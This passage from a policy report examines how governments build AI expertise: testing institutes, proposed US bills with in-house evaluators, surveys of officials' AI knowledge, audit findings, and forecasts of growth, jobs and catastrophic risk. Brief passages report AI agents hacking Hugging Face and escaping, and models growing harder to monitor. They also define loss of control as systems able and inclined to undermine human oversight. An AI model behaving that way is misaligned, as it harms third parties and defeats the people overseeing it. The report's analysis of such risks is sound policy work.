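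These institutes have produced some practical results. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Few OTA reports led to a change that quickly. British testers had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. But OpenAI had invited the testers in and wanted the flaws fixed. Neither case shows how a company would respond if an institute advised it to delay a profitable model by six months.

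The institutes also study only part of the problem. Laboratory tests cannot show whether widespread use of a model will lower wages or weaken a parliament. Economists, sociologists and historians would have to study those effects in workplaces and institutions over many years.

### Proposals for a regulator with inspectors

Several members of Congress now want to give government experts legal powers. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) covers principles that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, published in October. A month earlier, ARI (2026) and other campaign organisations wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do. They asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by government, not companies.

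*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that were under consideration by early December. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ over who would do the testing and how much the government could demand.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

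The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Early testing matters because models can cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. These powers would let it forbid fully automated AI research.

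Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer wrote the SAFE AI Act with Republican Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argues that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework". The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. Some of it may be unavoidable because a regulator has to find evaluators first, but an office that already had trained staff could start sooner.

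The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power stations since the late 1970s and limits how long each can stay at one site, so that they do not grow too close to the operator. Bank supervision is a less encouraging precedent. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by David Beim, a finance professor, found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Inspectors who work inside a company get better information, but they may still lack the confidence to contradict the company.

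All three proposals concern safety more than spending. An evaluator at OpenAI would not stop a ministry from buying an unsuitable chatbot or require anyone to study its effect on jobs. The proposals would help a public buyer indirectly, since the buyer could ask someone other than the seller for test results.

### Experts who depend on the companies

The most serious doubt about in-house expertise is whether it can stay independent of the industry. In Britain, for example, the state is providing £100 million for the biosecurity laboratory, while OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory's scientists may come to rely on two firms whose products other British officials have to test. The government could reduce this risk by reserving money to buy the same services itself, and by separating the people who accept credits from those who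 judge the companies.

Testers who need a company's permission for access also have a reason to avoid embarrassing it. A legal right of access, as in the SAFE AI Act, would remove much of that pressure. So would a rule requiring testers to publish their findings on a fixed date, leaving out only the dangerous details.

Careers are harder to regulate. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, later led safety work at the American institute that became CAISI, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His public warnings do not suggest that he has become an industry advocate, but an evaluator who hopes to work at a laboratory may hesitate to fail its model. Governments can require a waiting period before staff join a company they have tested. A long wait would discourage applicants, and government already struggles to hire in this field, so combining higher pay with a short wait would probably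 work better than either alone.

Congress relies heavily on fellowships such as the Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress, in which outside organisations place technical people in government offices. The Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff. Critics say such programmes too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks they do more good than harm, especially when fellows stay in government, but asks why the legislature does not hire the people itself. The money involved is small. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer, slightly more than OTA's last annual budget in today's money. Much of that lobbying concerned other subjects.

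A legislature without its own experts may also let companies write the first draft of its laws. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Companies are entitled to propose laws, and their engineers have knowledge that legislators need. But it takes technical and legal skill to notice that a safety bill would weaken the government's powers, and in this case much of the criticism came from outside campaigners.

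Politicians may still doubt the neutrality of experts who are independent of industry. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some of the outside organisations that test AI models have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the research on AI risk. Evaluators who take no money from AI companies often take it from donors with strong views about AI. Public funding would make them less dependent on those donors but expose them to the kind of budget vote that ended OTA. A government could spread that risk by funding several groups that answer to different authorities, such as an office for the legislature, a testing institute for ministers, and university researchers on long grants, so that no single vote or donor could silence all of them.

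## How much officials understand

The argument for in-house experts depends on officials knowing too little about AI to manage without them. Most writers on AI policy take this for granted, but it is hard to check. Researchers have mostly asked officials how well informed they feel or which policies they favour, and neither question measures what they know. Officials may underestimate their own knowledge, and they may hold firm views on regulation while knowing almost nothing about AI.

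Nobody appears to have published a test of what serving legislators in any country know about AI. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI gave 1,547 American adults a 20-question quiz on what AI can do, and only 16% scored above 60%, GeekWire reported. The quiz covered whether AI can write its own programs. The answer is much less debatable now than it was in 2021, so a similar quiz for legislators would need regular updates.

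The closest evidence on politicians comes from Norway. In *The Design and Evaluation of a Hands-on AI Literacy Workshop for Politicians*, Hopsø and Svanæs describe a three-hour course for lawmakers, which they tested on a small group of young politicians. A pilot like this can help improve the course, but it cannot show how much members of a parliament know about AI.

Self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test of what people know about AI. In March 2026, 45% of American adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, nearly three times the share who passed the 2021 quiz. The figures are five years apart and come from different questions, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on self-ratings. Politicians' ratings seem no more reliable. In 2023, several members of Congress rated their understanding of AI out of ten for Fox News' *AI stumps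 some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem*. Nancy Mace gave herself eight or nine, Ted Lieu, who studied computer science, gave himself "about a five", and Cynthia Lummis gave herself 1.5.

### Surveys of officials

The largest recent survey, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz et al., 2025), covered 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. Slightly more than half (52% in the paper's summary, 54% in its results) did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI. This is a demanding measure of confidence, since a person can know a good deal about AI and still feel unready to make decisions about it.

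Other survey questions covered officials' opinions, some about effects as far away as 2100. Support for regulating AI rose significantly between the two waves, and by 2023 a majority of the Republican officials favoured it. Officials clearly changed their minds within a year, but the survey cannot show whether they had learned anything. They also buy things like police software and chatbots for residents, and do not approve supercomputers or military contracts.

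State legislators control larger budgets, but few of them answer surveys. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 and received replies from 129 offices, about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The researchers asked how much the legislators had heard about AI, what they had done about it, such as attending hearings or sponsoring bills, and what they thought of it, but not how well they understood it. Given a choice between "It is too soon to regulate AI; we don't know enough about it yet" and a statement that the risks of waiting are too large, 65% chose the latter.

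Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports on a newer and even smaller poll, an anonymous survey in March 2026 that 40 of Ohio's 132 legislators answered. Most respondents use AI in their work, and 38% were undecided about whether government should use it more. The results by party suggest that 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans took part, so the 73% of Democrats who want federal regulation would be 11 people. Only four respondents (10%) mainly associated AI with lost jobs.

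YouGov surveyed 108 of the 650 members of Britain's House of Commons in 2023. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. This question comes closer to long-term effects than those in most surveys, which ask about AI in general. It is unclear whether anybody understands those effects, so the low figure may reflect good judgement as much as ignorance.

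More recent British evidence comes from Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict rules on advanced AI. Between late 2024 and May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez judged that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot. One staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". García Martínez talked to the parliamentarians at length, which no pollster did, but these are one person's impressions of people who agreed to a meeting, and someone who gives briefings for a living has an incentive to conclude that people need them.

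| Survey | Who answered | Main result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local US officials, 2022 and 2023 | 524, then 504 | 52% or 54% did not feel adequately informed | Confidence |
| US state legislators, 2021–22 | 129 of 7,355 (2%) | 65% would start regulating now | Opinion |
| British MPs, 2023 | 108 of 650 (17%) | 23% felt they understood AI's implications | Confidence |
| British parliamentarians, 2024–25 | Over 70 who accepted a briefing | 80–85% only somewhat familiar with AI | A campaigner's impression |
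| Ohio legislators, 2026 | 40 of 132 (30%) | 38% undecided on more AI in government | Opinion |

There is little to add about officials outside Britain and the United States. According to the IPU, the worldwide association of parliaments, Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its members and staff to plan their training and found uneven knowledge and significant gaps in awareness of AI governance. A survey of American congressional aides asked only for their opinions. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), published in February, reports that 57% want a mixture of federal and state rules for AI. The original report, HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, does not give the number of participants.

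These findings only weakly support the claim that officials understand little about how AI works. Low response rates could bias the results in either direction. Legislators with an interest in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, which would make the rest look better informed than they are. Those who already know the subject have less reason to accept a briefing, which would make García Martínez's estimate understate how much legislators know.

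How legislators handle a bill may show their understanding better than their answers to a pollster. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that helps judges decide which defendants to release before trial. Supporters first wanted proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents doubted that bias was a real problem, and it was unclear how anyone would test for it. The sponsor, Greg Chaney, then focused on a simpler complaint, that outsiders had "no way to know how much weight is placed on a given factor". The legislature unanimously passed a version that opened the software's documents to the public, with no exception for trade secrets.

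The people in that debate understood that a court was relying on a calculation it could not inspect, and they needed to know that rather than how to build a risk score. They had help from the American Bail Coalition, one of the bill's strongest supporters, whose industry stood to lose business to the software.

### Where officials learn about AI

Idaho's legislators were lucky that an organised group wanted them to look inside the software. More often, the people who can tell officials the most about AI are those selling it. This is easiest to measure at congressional hearings, because the witnesses are on record. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025.

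Companies supply a growing share of witnesses, but Congress also hears from more academics each year than it used to. The published percentages for 2017–18 are consistent with a total of 23 witnesses, including three from companies and six from universities. Those for 2025 work out at 38 from companies and 15 from universities, or about two and a half company witnesses for every academic. Government witnesses fell from 35% to 10% of the total. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, but by its own figures the "other" category, which includes charities and campaign groups, was slightly larger in 2025, at 38% of witnesses.

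Between 2017 and 2025, House committees heard 49 witnesses on AI in national security and defence, 36 on finance and economic policy, and only 15 on education and the workforce. Even if every witness had been independent, a member who attended every hearing would have learned far more about military competition than about how AI will affect jobs.

Lobbyists do much of their work outside hearings, where no opposing witness can answer them. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, found that about 450 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying grew from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Meta and Google each spend far more. In Brussels, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's yearly lobbying budget, which covers many subjects besides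 AI, at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million two years earlier. Several British parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology companies often lobby them about AI's benefits, and that a briefing on its risks was a change from this.

Schiff and Schiff, who also worked on the state legislator survey, tested what gets legislators' attention. In late 2021, they and a nonpartisan think tank sent about 7,300 state legislators one of six randomly chosen emails, each with an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial recognition match, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with fact sheets. A control email only described the think tank.

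The researchers counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended the webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30% over the control email, and expert information did about as well. The increase is relative, so if 10% of legislators had responded to the control email, about 13% would have responded to a story. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about the economy among legislators of both parties.

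Schiff and Schiff's experiment measured legislators' interest by their clicks and did not test what they learned, so it does not show that stories help legislators get up to speed quickly, as Schiff and Schiff think. It does suggest that a lobbyist with a good anecdote can get a legislator's attention as easily as a researcher with data. Interest was also higher in states that had not yet passed any AI laws, where legislators presumably had the most to learn. But legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded much more than poorly resourced ones, so free information may be least helpful to the legislatures that need it most.

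Who testifies may also affect how legislators vote. Jacobson and colleagues compare two bills in Colorado. The first, in 2021, proposed rules on AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two agents opposed it or asked for large changes, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later six academics testified on a bill to restrict facial recognition, all in favour, and it passed with some Republican support. But distrust of government surveillance is common in both parties, so the academics may have mattered less than they appear to have.

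Still, academics are among the few sources that both parties say they would listen to. When Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators to rank seven groups, Republicans placed private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. But on ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second on average. Extra witnesses from companies or campaign groups would therefore be unlikely to make up for the falling share of academics at congressional hearings.

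Few legislators have anyone on their staff to check what they hear. García Martínez reports that British MPs usually have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. A single meeting can therefore strongly influence their views. One in three of the parliamentarians whom ControlAI briefed later backed its campaign, which describes AI as an extinction risk to humanity. They may have been right to back it, but an organisation with a different message might have persuaded some of the same people if it had 45 minutes of their time. American state legislators are also under pressure, having introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 48 states in 2026, by Transformer's count.

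Some members of Congress and their staff now use chatbots to write speeches, draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A member of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staff pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of the annual defence bill. People who use these tools every day learn something about the tools' strengths and mistakes, as supporters of early adoption expect, but a committee could end up asking an AI company questions written by the company's own product. Wilson (2026) proposed to Congress that a team of six train its offices in AI.

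### What auditors have found

Auditors have better evidence than pollsters about how well officials know what the money buys, because auditors can compare a programme's records with what was promised. Most of their reports on AI so far date from 2023 to 2025.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, examined the European Commission's AI plans of 2018 and 2021 in *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024). The Commission had increased its spending on AI research, but this had not brought in much more private money. The auditors found that the EU's investment targets had not changed since 2018 and were too vague, and that the Commission had no system for monitoring how its AI investments performed. They reported that the gap between American and European investment more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, leaving Europe more than €10 billion behind.

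That vagueness helps explain how OECD researchers could later arrive at a figure thirteen times the EU's annual target. A commissioner who asked whether Europe was investing enough in AI could have received opposite answers from two careful groups of experts, and more technical training would not have helped. In 2025, a year after the audit, the Commission announced the gigafactories, which involve far more money and need clear measures of success even more.

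Britain's National Audit Office surveyed government bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Of the 87 that replied, 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes, and 70% described a lack of skills as a barrier. A follow-up report by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, *Use of AI in Government* (2025), found that around half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. An estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were out of date, which makes it harder to supply AI with good data. By January 2025 departments had published only 33 records of the algorithms they use, though government policy requires central departments to publish these records.

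The committee found that departments had carried out many AI trials, but the government had no systematic way to bring together what they had learned. A hospital trust could therefore repeat a mistake that a tax office had already made. This finding qualifies the argument that governments learn about AI by running it. Officials can learn a good deal that way, but only if somebody collects the results and passes them on.

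In the United States, the Government Accountability Office found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 large civilian agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. The agencies have to keep lists of these uses, but 15 of the 20 lists were incomplete or inaccurate. In a second report that month, the auditors found that the Defense Department, the largest federal buyer of AI, had not defined who belonged to its AI workforce, so it could not say how many AI specialists it had or needed. By July 2025 the auditors had recounted uses at 11 agencies and found that the total had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. Uses of generative AI grew from 32 to 282.

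These audits are the strongest evidence for the complaint that officials are uninformed, though they mostly describe poor record-keeping. Vacant posts, outdated computers and unreliable lists also affect government technology projects unrelated to AI. It is still concerning that agencies are adding AI systems faster than some can list the ones they have. But this gap is the easiest to close, because governments already know how to keep an inventory and set a measurable target.

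### Relying on specialists

A common reply to the complaint that politicians don't understand AI is that they don't need to, just as they don't need to understand vaccines or jet engines. Combs (2026), in *The most overrated AI question asked of politicians*, suggests that voters shouldn't necessarily expect elected officials to be AI experts. Legislators fund cancer research, for example, without being able to read a scan.

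García Martínez uses the same industries to argue for stricter rules. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, drug companies must complete trials in several phases, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. García Martínez asks why AI companies should not also have to show that their products are safe before releasing them. The two arguments are compatible. Politicians can safely know little about aircraft because competent people inspect them and can refuse to certify them.

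American drug regulators see a company's trial data and can refuse approval. The trials measure outcomes that the company and the regulator agreed on beforehand, and doctors report side effects once a drug is on sale. After an air crash, an investigator independent of the aviation regulator looks for the cause. AI oversight has some of these features. Government institutes employ skilled testers, but the testers mostly work with the companies' consent and cannot block a product. A 2025 California law requires large developers to disclose safety incidents, and that year the EU began to require risk assessments for the most powerful general-purpose models. Most other AI systems that governments buy do not need approval from any outside specialist.

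Employing specialists does not guarantee that officials understand a technology either. The US Federal Aviation Administration had decades of experience and full legal powers, both of which the AI testing institutes lack, but it left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Politicians also don't always trust the specialists they have. In a 2023 YouGov survey, only 6% of British MPs thought that existing regulators had the skills to handle AI (UKTN, *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds*, 2023). The AI Security Institute did not exist yet, so the figure would probably be higher today. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey of US state legislators, support for funding more government expertise was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.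 Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that technical talent is scarce in general, "but especially on the right". The lower support and the scarcity of talent may reinforce each other, since a party that employs few technical people has few members who can argue for hiring more.

Even specialists do not fully understand how AI works. García Martínez quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as guessing that researchers understand perhaps 3% of it. But a regulator can approve a drug without knowing its mechanism, provided that trials reliably show what the drug does. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. Relying on trials works less well for AI because a drug has a fixed formula and a list of approved uses, while a developer may update a model every few months and customers use it for tasks that nobody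 tested. A government could reduce this problem by buying AI for one named purpose and testing it again after each update.

The comparison with medicine and aviation is less useful for long-term effects. Aviation regulators certify that aircraft are safe to fly, but no regulator was ever asked to approve the effects of cheap flights on the climate or seaside towns, and governments funded airports anyway. People who want officials to foresee AI's effects on work and political power are therefore asking for more than governments achieved with aircraft. They may be justified if AI's effects are larger or harder to reverse. But an official who wanted to defer to specialists about employment in 2050 would find economists and computer scientists who disagree, and would have to decide whom to believe.

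## Whether anyone can foresee AI's long-term effects

Teaching officials what specialists know about AI's long-term effects would help only if the specialists know a good deal. If economists and computer scientists cannot foresee the effects either, officials' limited understanding is due more to the limits of current knowledge than to the officials themselves.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an agreed account of what specialists know. Governments commissioned the series at the 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 report. According to the report, 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel, but the independent writers had the final say over the text. The report makes no policy recommendations.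 Its senior advisers hold a range of views, and they include Geoffrey Hinton, who has long warned about losing control of AI, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist who expects AI to add very little to growth.

Bengio and colleagues want to help governments with what they call the evidence dilemma. AI changes within months, but evidence about its effects on society accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected in the meantime. Collingridge worried that waiting makes a technology harder to change, whereas Bengio and colleagues worry more about harm that occurs during the wait. They are mainly concerned with safeguards, but spending can also mean acting on little evidence. For example, a government that signs a ten-year contract for a data centre is relying on an assumption about AI's future,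 even if nobody has stated it.

The evidence is strongest for harms that have already happened, such as fraud with AI-generated media and attacks on computer systems, so an official who read the whole report would learn most about these and least about effects decades away. The evidence on jobs is early and mixed. Some single studies of people's own skills have striking results. In one, doctors were about 6% worse at spotting tumours without AI three months after they began working with it. But few researchers have followed users for long, and Bengio and colleagues call the idea that many such losses could weaken whole institutions "highly speculative". Researchers studying loss of human control rely on laboratory experiments, modelling and theory.

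### Economic growth

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth vary widely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones. Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would leave the economy less than 1% larger after a decade than it would be without AI. The OECD estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it, or up to about 14% over ten years. Anton Korinek modelled an economy in which AI can do almost any job, and found that productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. At that rate, productivity would increase fivefold in a decade, but wages would collapse unless governments redistributed the gains.

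*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) traces the gap to whether forecasters assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, will arrive and then improve itself. In the high estimates, it does, and more output would pay for more AI, which would produce more ideas and so more output. The low estimates are based on gradual gains, held back by slow adoption and limited demand.

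A single step that AI cannot speed up may break that loop. Suppose a new drug needs two years of laboratory work and six years of trials. AI that eliminated the laboratory work would shorten the process by only a quarter. People who expect explosive growth reply that sufficiently capable AI would find ways around such obstacles, for instance by predicting the results of trials. Neither side can prove its case from past data, because no earlier technology could do research by itself.

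Karger and colleagues tested whether better forecasts of what AI can do would be enough to foresee its effects. They described three levels of AI ability in 2030 and asked people to forecast the economy under each. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the participants included 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, and 38 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The survey closed in February 2026.

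The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5% overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario. The extra percentage point would make the American economy about 25% larger by 2050. But in the rapid scenario, the economists thought there was an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would be anywhere from 1% to 7%. An economy doubles in about 70 years at 1% growth and in about ten at 7%.

Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Experts who agree about the technology can therefore still disagree about growth, which complicates the explanation based on AGI. Economists who expected modest effects pointed to the decades electricity took to raise productivity, an ageing population, and the time needed to build power stations.

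### White-collar jobs

The effect on jobs should be easier to see, because governments count jobs every month. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) report an estimate by two American research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than past growth would predict. The researchers compared the actual 31.9 million jobs with the roughly 33.4 million expected from the 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

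AI is only one possible cause, and the researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree. The timing gives these other explanations some support, because the decline began a year after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates steeply, but only five months after ChatGPT's launch, before many companies could have reorganised their work around it. The size of the shortfall also depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, there would be no shortfall. However, AI may have contributed, because entry-level job advertisements have fallen 3% to 8% below their recent average in industries that use AI widely and have hardly changed in the broader economy.

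If AI were replacing young workers, their employment should have fallen most at the companies using it, so comparing employers is a better test than comparing totals. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but Karger and colleagues note that it had no clear link to whether a company had adopted generative AI. The Danish result does not completely rule out AI as a cause, because a company might stop hiring juniors in expectation of tools it has not yet bought.

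Forecasts of job losses are hard to compare because they count different things. In the rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues' experts attributed the loss of about 10 million American jobs by 2050 to AI. The consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, estimate that 11 million American workers (range 6 million to 16 million) may have to change occupations, although they think the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, describes three scenarios from Anthropic. In the headline scenario, the losses would occur within four years. If there are 31.9 million white-collar jobs, a fifth would be more than 6 million.

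These two outcomes would require different responses. Eleven million people changing occupation over a decade would need training and help with moving. Six million people losing office jobs in four years would need income immediately, and many of them would be competing for the same vacancies.

### Loss of human control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either impossible or extremely costly. This would require systems that are able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and have the opportunity to do so, such as through access to computing networks. Experts disagree about all three conditions.

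Moderate disagreements about each condition can produce a large disagreement about the risk. If one expert puts the chance of the first condition at 50%, the second (given the first) at 20% and the third (given both) at 50%, multiplying them gives a risk of 5%. Another expert who chooses 90%, 60% and 90% gets about 49%.

Estimates in the recent surveys vary widely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the median of 5% or 10% in the 2023 survey that Jones used, pointing out that the organisers asked about outcomes as bad as extinction in four different ways and got similar answers. The number is therefore less likely to result from the wording of one question, but people can answer consistently about something they cannot know. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to work out the odds of such an outcome. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts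 them at 99% or more, while other experts find the idea implausible.

Newer answers come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In May and June 2026 its staff asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probabilities:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
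|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures include deaths from a weapon that people built with AI's help and leave out a takeover in which most people survived, so they are not estimates of loss of control. The panel's 10% is therefore not directly comparable with Christiano's even odds of a takeover, which also assumed the fastest possible development. If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

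Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control, partly because AI agents could not yet work alone for long. OpenAI's agents escaped later in 2026, which was far from a takeover but made part of the assessment look dated within a year. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so evidence about the risk of losing control may become harder to collect as the models improve.

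### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been forecasting AI for long enough that researchers can now score some of their predictions. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

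*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a tournament held in 2018 and 2019 on the forecasting website Metaculus, with 100 questions designed to be useful to policymakers. The community scored 0.146 on the questions that had answers by then, which is clearly better than guessing, though easy questions make a good score easier to get.

A harder test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had been settled by 2025. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%. The superforecasters' forecast works out to a Brier score of about 0.95, close to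 the worst possible. Across four AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

The forecasters expected far too much from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend in a straight line. Pooling everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but the pooled forecast did not beat the rule either. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had named regular trends and pooled judgement as two reasons to hope that experts could forecast AI. The trend rule's success supports the first reason, although the rule also did well because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

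Knowledge of AI seems to help people forecast its progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes another contest, run by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which his own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the most reliable. Professional superforecasters on another website underestimated progress the most.

By 2025, forecasts of AI test scores had become quite good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the year's results with the predictions of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress.

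| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench, where an expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
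| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The last two rows, which concern the world outside the laboratory, have the largest errors relative to the actual results. Even people who expected AI to transform everything underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half. They also expected three times as much public concern as there was.

Progress has stayed fast since then. In January 2025, Long Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert-level questions from many subjects. The best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with access to tools such as web search. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025, so people who followed the trend had some warning.

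Forecasts of how long a task AI can complete have become outdated faster. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. In late 2025 the figure was about 30 minutes, and Bengio and colleagues noted that it had been doubling every seven months. That trend implied about 50 minutes by May 2026, but METR's figure that month for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was 3 hours and 6 minutes. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the Forecasting Research Institute was then asking its panel to forecast the longest such task by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, which the model had nearly reached with more than seven months left.

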